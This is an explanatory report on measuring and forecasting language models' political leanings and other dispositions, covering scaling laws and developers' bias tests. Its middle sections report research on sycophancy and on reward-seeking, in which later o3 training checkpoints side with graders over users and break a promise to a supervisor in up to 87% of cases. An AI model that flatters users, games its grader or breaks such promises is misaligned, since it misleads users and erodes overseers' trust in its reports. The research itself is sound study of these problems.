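If a model misreads some dilemmas, its values can look weaker than they are, just as random answers made a political lean look smaller in the earlier Wahl-O-Mat example. A researcher who saw only the answers could therefore mistake better comprehension for a change in values.

A better test would score comprehension and attitude on the same scenarios. To test comprehension of the deer scenario, the researcher would ask what happens if the driver says nothing or answers "yes". For Newcomb's problem, the researcher would ask what each theory recommends and why. The two models' attitudes would be compared only on scenarios that both understood. If the gap disappeared, comprehension would explain it, and if it remained, the models would differ in attitude. The comprehension questions should go in a separate conversation, because thinking a dilemma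 through can change the answer. Pfeffer and colleagues made a simple check of this kind by asking the models how many people would die.

The Moral Machine results offer a rough test of whether a model understood the question, because some of the factors are much less controversial than others. People strongly prefer saving humans over pets, so a model that does the opposite has probably misread the question. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B slightly preferred saving pets, and Llama 3.1 8B preferred saving the smaller group. The difference between these models and the 70B versions is therefore only weak evidence of a change in values.

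Claude 3 Opus passed the same check, with an effect of 0.9 for saving humans over pets. Yet it favoured less fit people over fitter ones and low-status people over high-status ones, with effects of about −0.5 and −0.3. People's preferences ran in the opposite direction, with effects of 0.2 and 0.3. Misreading is unlikely to explain this pattern. Claude 3 Sonnet shared Opus's preferences, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to people overall, so such values can change between versions.

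## Does more training make models side with users or graders?

Instruction tuning has made several model families more likely to repeat a user's opinion, a habit researchers call sycophancy. In one reinforcement-learning run, a model also became more likely to do whatever it had learned would earn reward. Either change can be mistaken for a new view on the question itself. Suppose 70% of the users who mention their politics lean left. A small model that ignores their politics and splits its answers evenly seems neutral. A larger model that always agrees with the user gives left-leaning answers 70% of the time, but would seem conservative if most users leaned right. Most of the questionnaires in earlier sections didn't mention a user's views, so sycophancy doesn't directly explain their results, but it could badly distort a leaning measured from real conversations.

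### Repeating the user's opinion

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models, which are now several generations old. Each prompt combined a survey question that had no correct answer, on politics, philosophy or language research, with a description of the user that revealed the user's view. The share of answers matching that view rose by 19.8% (presumably percentage points) from the 8B base model to the 62B one, and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning raised this share further at every size, by 26.0% for the 8B model. When the researchers removed the user's view from the prompt, the models did not favor the answers that would have matched it.

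Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason why larger models should be more sycophantic, but suggested in a footnote that they may be better at identifying which option fits the user. This probably explains part of the trend. Even a model with a strong tendency to agree with users can tailor its answer on business regulation to a liberal user only if it can predict how a liberal would answer.

The instruction-tuned models sometimes agreed with users on matters of fact as well as opinion. They mostly rejected absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when asked about them directly, but they tended to agree when the user was a mathematics professor who endorsed the sum.

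The researchers tried to reduce the habit by fine-tuning the models on simple claims whose truth didn't depend on the user, such as whether a film review was positive. They left out any claim that a model judged wrongly without a user's opinion, because such examples could teach it to answer at random. The fine-tuning lowered agreement on the opinion questions by 4.7–10.0%. The 8B model's agreement fell by 8.8%, about a third of what instruction tuning had added. The larger models also stopped endorsing the false sums, but the 8B model began to endorse all of them.

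So even in 2023, sycophancy did not always increase with model size. In preliminary tests, Wei and colleagues found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, possibly because of extra fine-tuning or hidden instructions.

### Base models that ignore the hint

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five matched pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They used multiple-choice questions with correct answers and added one of seven misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply by the model. An answer counts as flipped if the model was right without the cue but, with the cue, chose the wrong answer it pointed to.

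| Model | Flipped answers, base | Flipped answers, chat | Base as a share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

Four of the base models hardly ever followed the cues. But a model that always answers "A" would be right whenever A was correct, and would never flip, whatever the user suggested. As earlier sections described, base models often favour one option, so some of this apparent independence may be a failure to respond to the prompt.

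Qwen is the exception, and earlier chat models may already have influenced its base model. Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but couldn't test it.

The researchers also looked for a direction in each model's activations that separates flipped answers from those that held. In the chat models, a flipped answer scored higher along this direction than an unflipped one 69–82% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. They gave the base models the same prompts and checked whether their activations could predict which answers the chat model would flip. In the four base models other than Qwen, the signal was only 1 to 9 percentage points after adjusting for question difficulty. The researchers conclude that post-training strengthens the direction three- to fivefold.

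That multiple is rough, because the researchers subtracted the effect of question difficulty only for the base models. It also obscures a difference between cues that matters for sycophancy. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the figure was 70% in the base models and 83% in the chat models. For the five other cues in this comparison, it was 54% and 73%. The base models therefore seem to register a user's opinion fairly well, and post-training mainly changes whether that opinion affects the answer.

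Subtracting the direction from the chat models' activations corrected 7–20% of the flipped answers, while subtracting a random direction corrected less than 5%. So the direction influences the answers, but most of the habit must come from something else. The models had to answer with a single letter, and in a pilot where they reasoned first, the direction was much weaker and largely unrelated to the original one.

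In OLMo 2, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning, and by then the internal direction was almost as clear as in the finished model. Most of the change in this family therefore came before any preference training, which fits poorly with the common explanation that sycophancy arises because human raters reward agreement. In Wei and colleagues' explanation, which fits better, instruction tuning trains a model to do what the user asks, and the data may contain nothing that separates a user's instructions from a user's opinions.

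### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that instruction tuning increases agreement with users. Their results for base models seem to conflict. PaLM base models became much more sycophantic with size, but base models in four of the five families Gupta tested almost never followed cues.

The most obvious difference is model size, since Gupta and colleagues tested nothing above 9B and the large increases in PaLM came between 8B and 540B. The questions differ too. Gupta and colleagues counted only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so a cue had to overcome knowledge of the right answer. An opinion question has no right answer for the model to know, so a slight pull towards the user could decide its response. The PaLM prompts also ended partway through an assistant's reply, with the words "I believe the best answer is". A base model can continue this as a conversation,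 and its training text presumably includes many conversations in which a helper agrees with the other person.

Testing a large base model on Gupta's questions, or a small one on Wei's with the answer order varied, would show which difference between the studies matters most. Neither study covers a model released in 2026, so they don't show how readily current chatbots adopt a user's politics. Wei's results with synthetic data suggest that this depends heavily on whether the developer has trained the model not to.

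### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the reward model or checking program that scores a model's answers. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards, as long as the developers want what the grader rewards. To tell the two kinds of model apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) set up cases where the developers want one thing and the grader rewards another.

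The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI, started with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which graders reward double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

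grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader likes them − rate when the user likes them

If the first copy uses double quotes 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that simply favoured double quotes would have a gap of zero.

Stating only the grader's preference didn't work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. When the preferences are put in the prompt instead, models may recognise that they are being tested. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives an example in which a model sides with users because it expects graders to reward that, and its answer would have counted as loyalty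 to users.

The main experiment used several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions is the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the versions' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little. That makes it unlikely that later versions had only become better at absorbing documents in general.

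A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to require it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
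|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's preference changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The documents didn't teach the late version to lie, since it already broke its promises at a rate close to 87% before reading any of them. After it learned from the documents that graders reward honesty, it broke its promises only 9% of the time, even though the same documents said its developer preferred a finished task. An honesty test alone would have made that copy look trustworthy.

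### How far the result extends

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each copy had learned to please. A version that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests had a grader gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

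The increase in o3 comes from one run, and people have looked for it in only one other model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had far less of this training than o3, which might explain the difference, but the trend may also depend on the particular tasks and graders OpenAI used.

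Evidence from 2026 models concerns awareness of graders, which a model can have without obeying them. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward. The drop in reward shows that the representation affected behaviour, which is closer to what the o3 experiment measured.

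The trend may not show up in a model's written reasoning. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 both reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts.

The tests covered coding, and a model that follows graders on coding tasks may not follow them on questions about immigration. But if it did, a political questionnaire would partly measure which answers the model expects a test to reward. The model's score could then change when it learned something new about graders, even if its politics stayed the same.

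### How an unrewarded trait can spread

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if no grader rewards it. Suppose half of a model's answers to mathematics problems are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are in a formal style, so 50% of all answers are formal. If training doubles the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one, the formal share rises to 53%, because formal answers were more often correct.

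The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of change. When training alters only how common each answer is, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = covariance of trait and growth / average growth

Growth is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability before the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%. In the example, it is 2 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, so the average is 1.5. Dividing the covariance, 0.05, by this average gives the rise of about 3 percentage points. The increase stops at 60%, when there are no wrong answers left to select against.

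*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small artificial model trained with GRPO. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched both changes. In principle, training on mathematics could therefore shift a model's political leaning, if correct solutions tended to be written in the voice of a type of writer with that leaning.

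Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, proposes that training on more varied tasks is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. One possible reason, mentioned in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is that varied training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances.

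A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model can solve each type of task either with a trick that works only on that type or by reasoning about the grader, which works on all of them. The trick starts out 1,000 times as likely as reasoning about the grader. Each of the 12 training rounds doubles the weight of both strategies for the task being trained on. What the model learns about graders carries over to every other task, but the tricks do not.

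| Types of task | Rounds that strengthen each trick | Rounds that strengthen grader reasoning | Final share of grader reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 6% |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 34% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 67% |

Every row uses the same amount of training. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could also become dominant from a very low starting probability if the training was varied enough.

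The calculation assumes that learning carries over perfectly and that both strategies succeed equally often, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A bigger weakness is that trying to do what the user wants is as general a strategy as reasoning about the grader, and it earns the same reward where the grader is accurate. OpenAI reports that mixing a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human welfare into a broader programme improved a model's results on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and cheating. This doesn't prove that good intentions carry over to other tasks, because a reward-seeking model might also do well on such tests. Still, variety in training doesn't by itself favour the grader over the user. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader is wrong, for example when it accepts code that passes the tests without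 doing the job.

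## How far can the character of a future model be forecast?

Before training a large model, a developer can estimate from small ones how well it will predict text. No comparable method exists for estimating whether it will lean left, avoid risk or agree with its users. Text-prediction forecasts work for reasons that mostly don't apply to dispositions.

### Why prediction loss is forecastable

Prediction loss is the average penalty a model gets for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. It is the logarithm of the perplexity that Lerner and Yvon measured. The most widely used scaling law for it is

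loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants to results from small models, then use them to predict the loss of a large one.

The law describes a single quantity, averaged over so many tokens that chance hardly affects it, and the training runs behind it differ only in model size and amount of data. But poorly tuned training can hide the curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 the curve was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Even then, they warn, small errors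 grow with extrapolation.

Performance on single tasks scales less regularly. On some tasks it improves steadily with model size, while on others it levels off or gets worse, and Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. One reason is that average loss doesn't show which tokens a model predicts well, so two models with the same loss can have different abilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks using individual token probabilities from the first fifth of the model's training run. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the standard curve.

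The network's accuracy still varied a lot by task. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible ending to a short passage, its average error was 0.5 points, while guessing the task's average accuracy gave an error of 6.6. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the network did only slightly better than the guess, with an error of 5.3 compared with 7.0. The standard curve's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models.

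Dispositions are even further removed from loss. Suppose the training text supports and opposes immigration equally often. One model gives supportive continuations a probability of 70%, and another gives them 30%. On the choice between the two stances, both have an average loss of

−½ ln 0.7 − ½ ln 0.3 ≈ 0.78

The two models have identical losses but lean in opposite directions. Further pretraining should pull both towards the even split in the text, so the data provide a kind of target for a base model. Post-training then moves the model towards a target the developer chose, which can't be inferred from a curve fitted to text-prediction loss.

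### Extending the leftward trend to a trillion parameters

A forecast from the Wahl-O-Mat scores shows how much goes wrong without these conditions. The small, medium and large models averaged 9%, 14% and 22% left of centre. If their sizes are 7.5, 32 and 70 billion parameters, the best-fitting straight line is

score ≈ −2.9 + 12.7 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds 12.7 percentage points. At one trillion parameters, the base-10 logarithm of size in billions is 3, so the forecast is about 35% left of centre.

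The line accounts for 91% of the variation between the three averages, but almost any rising series of three points would fit a line about that well. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a new observation gives a 95% interval from −55% to 125%, which covers most of the scale and extends past its left-hand end at 100%. Leaving out the group of largest models lowers the forecast to 26%, and leaving out the group of smallest models raises it to 49%. The forecast also extrapolates beyond the data, since the largest group's models are only about nine times the size of the smallest group's, and a trillion parameters is 14 times larger still.

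The score has a ceiling, which a straight line ignores. Imagine a model that answers every statement exactly as Die Linke does. It would still agree with the other parties on many statements, say 75% with the Social Democrats and the Greens, 30% with the Christian Democrats and 25% with the AfD. Its score would then be

(−100 − 37.5 + 0 + 15 + 25) / 305 ≈ −0.32

or 32% left of centre. On these assumed figures, the forecast puts the trillion-parameter model to the left of the furthest-left party.

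The averages also mix model families. Lines fitted separately to the two Llama families give about 28% for Llama 2 and 37% for Llama 3 at one trillion parameters, even though the same company made both.

All seven models had gone through post-training, so the forecast assumes that future developers will train their models in roughly the same way. If a developer trained the new model to answer "neutral" to 60% of the statements without changing its other answers, a lean of 35% would shrink to about 14%, the score of the medium group. It is reasonable to expect the next large chat model to score left of centre on this questionnaire, because so many existing ones do, but there is almost no reason to trust the figure of 35%.

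### Similar models, different answers

If size or capability fixed a model's character, leading models released within a few months of each other should give similar answers. A Washington Post audit, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), is a rough test of this. It put political questions from a Dartmouth and Stanford study to the models behind the main chatbots, with a limit of 30 words per answer. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

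According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and presented both sides in the rest, while Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90%. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

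The word limit drew most of the criticism. Anthropic replied that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The original study had used the same instructions with a longer limit. One critic repeated the test on GPT-5.5 with the Post's instructions and got similar results. Removing only the word limit cut the share of purely left-leaning answers to 62%, and also removing the other instructions cut it to 34%. The share fell to 16% when the critic then dropped questions on which one side's supposed position had little support among its own voters, such as whether the US should conquer territory for resources. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same steps cut the share from 38% to zero.

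So the 80% figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But every model had the same 30-word limit, and Gemini usually fitted both sides into it, so the limit alone can't explain why the models differed. GPT-5.5 also remained more one-sided than Claude at every step of the critic's test. The audit is good evidence that models of similar capability differ in what they leave out when space is short. Its percentages are a poor basis for forecasting, because removing the instructions changed GPT-5.5's result by more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

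A different test can even reverse the models' order. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and collected just over 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced texts, while Grok deviated clearly from the others on migration, crime and gender. The topics were Swedish, and the model versions may have differed from those the Post tested, but a prediction of GPT's place based on the American audit would have been badly wrong.

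The headline's "middle-ground" is also ambiguous. A model can end up between the parties by writing neutral texts on every issue, or by taking positions and siding with the left on half the issues and the right on the other half.

### The developers' own tests

Developers now run political tests on their own models, and a forecaster can learn from these tests what the developers are aiming for. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a set of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair approach the same topic from opposite political sides. For instance, one asks for arguments for Democratic healthcare policies and the other for Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checks whether the two responses are equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

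Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All six came out in 2025, so scores again varied widely among models of one period. But Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) and the others with one. The scores also depended on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that using GPT-5 as the grader changed Llama 4's score most, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted neutral-sounding responses that didn't do what the user had asked.

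A model gets full marks on this test if it argues equally well for both sides on request. The test doesn't measure which side the model takes when a user asks an open question. This may explain why Grok scored 96% but still stood out in the Swedish study, although that study may have used a later version of Grok.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics, each worded five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader looks for five faults, including personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and language that amplifies the user's anger, and gives a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The worst scores among the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so o3, the more capable reasoning model, was the more biased of the two.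 The models were less neutral on strongly worded liberal questions than on strongly worded conservative ones.

GPT-5 thinking graded the answers and was also one of the models under test, so it may have favoured answers like its own. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show political bias, but that is a share of responses on every subject. If 1% of responses were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

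Once a developer trains towards one of these tests and reports the score with every release, the next score is fairly easy to forecast, because it will probably be high. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of political requests, down from 5.1%.

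Behaviour outside the main score is less predictable, even within one company. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of each other on even-handedness, but that Sonnet 5 mentioned opposing perspectives almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. A forecast based on the even-handedness score would have missed this change, which users could easily notice.

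### Who sets the target

Developers write down some of what they want from their models. Since early 2024 Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to train Claude towards a list of traits, which include answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal" and respecting traditional values alongside progressive ones. OpenAI built the reference answers for its test from its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. A change in such a document can alter the next model's answers even if its size and pretraining text stay the same.

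A developer may not get the character it aims for. The social network Gab says it built its model Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Schaul found that Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok's results were similar but less extreme. The Decoder suggests that xAI, Grok's developer, trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. This would fit the finding that small models pick up political preferences from a teacher model's answers. A company that wants an unusual model but trains it on the same kind of data as other models may have to do much more to shape its character than one would expect from its stated goals.

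Customers also influence how neutral a model is. People in the Dartmouth and Stanford study preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party, which gives companies a commercial reason to aim for balance. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many of the tested models more neutral. Other customers may want a model that takes a side, and Anthropic allows businesses that build on Claude to configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. The same model can therefore have different political characters in different products, so a forecast has to name the product as well as the model.

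Governments can make neutrality a condition of sale. President Trump signed an executive order that AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI must deal with new federal procurement rules and the business risk of bias complaints. How much this has changed the models is unclear. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed significantly in response to Washington politics. Anthropic began training for neutrality before Trump returned to office, so the order can't have prompted it. A rule could still keep a developer from abandoning neutrality as a target, but comparing scores from before and after the order would not reveal that effect.

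### A forecast that can fail

A useful forecast specifies the disposition and how it will be measured before anyone has seen the result. For example, "Without a system prompt, the next model will take the left-leaning side in 55–65% of its non-neutral answers to these 200 questions" can be checked, while "The next model will lean left" is too vague. The test would need to include paraphrased and reversed versions of the questions and count neutral answers separately, for the reasons given earlier.

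The forecaster would then measure matched pairs in several sizes, along with versions saved during training. Olmo 3 would suit this because its intermediate versions are public. If a leaning is already clear in the base model, it is natural to extrapolate from pretraining text and model size. If it first appears after instruction tuning, the instruction data matter more, though the belief-bias experiment showed that the base model may still determine the direction of the leaning.

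Size and post-training data have to vary separately. Four sizes, three sets of post-training data and three random seeds for each combination would take 36 post-training runs. A simple starting formula for the results is

log-odds of a left-leaning answer = a + b × log₁₀(size) + c

where c has a different value for each set of post-training data. Log-odds suit this better than percentages because they can't produce a share above 100%. In the idealised formula from the first section, preference training also adds a fixed amount to them.

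Suppose base models choose the left-leaning answer 52% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 55% at 10 billion. The log-odds rise from 0.08 to 0.20. If they rise by the same amount again, they will reach 0.32 at 100 billion parameters, or 58%. Post-training that adds 1 to the log-odds would raise this to 79%, and post-training that subtracts 1 would lower it to 34%. In this example, an error about the developer's post-training data would affect the forecast far more than an error about the effect of size.

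The real effects may not be additive. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, documents about the charter changed the behaviour of the 12B and 27B Gemma models but not the 4B one. The 36 runs would reveal such differences if the smallest models were large enough to respond to the questions at all. Models of a few million parameters are enough to study loss, but even Gemma 3 1B answered political propositions at chance, so experiments on dispositions need far more compute.

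The forecaster then predicts the dispositions of a model that wasn't used in the fit. Hu and colleagues provide a good template because they held out new random seeds, a pretraining dataset, whole model families and 13 of their tasks. Their network also gave a range for each prediction. The ranges were meant to contain the true accuracy 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time. Even a good 80% range misses one time in five, so testing a forecaster's ranges this way takes dozens of predictions across several models and dispositions, not just one new chatbot.

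Every forecast should also be compared with the simple guess that the new model will behave like the developer's last one. If the forecast is 60%, the previous model scored 64% and the new one scores 66%, reusing the old score would have given an error of 2 points. The forecast's error of 6 points is worse, though it looks respectable on its own.

### What an outsider can know before release

Outsiders can measure the previous model's dispositions, read the developer's published specification and follow changes in the law. If the developer has published its test, as Anthropic has, they can also run it on current models. But they usually can't see the inputs that mattered most in the experiments described in earlier sections.

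*Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists both models' parameter counts, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Without the parameter counts, nobody outside the company can tell where these models fall on the size scale used in the trillion-parameter forecast.

Official documents add little to a forecast, and developers publish them when they release the model. Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It doesn't give the proportions or name the other models.

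An outsider's best forecast starts from the previous model's behaviour and adjusts for any announced change in how the developer wants the model to behave. This method would have worked well for Claude's even-handedness scores, but the results for Grok suggest that it works badly when an owner decides to change a model's politics. The developer can rewrite the system prompt at any time after release, so a forecast should either exclude the system prompt or specify a dated version of it.
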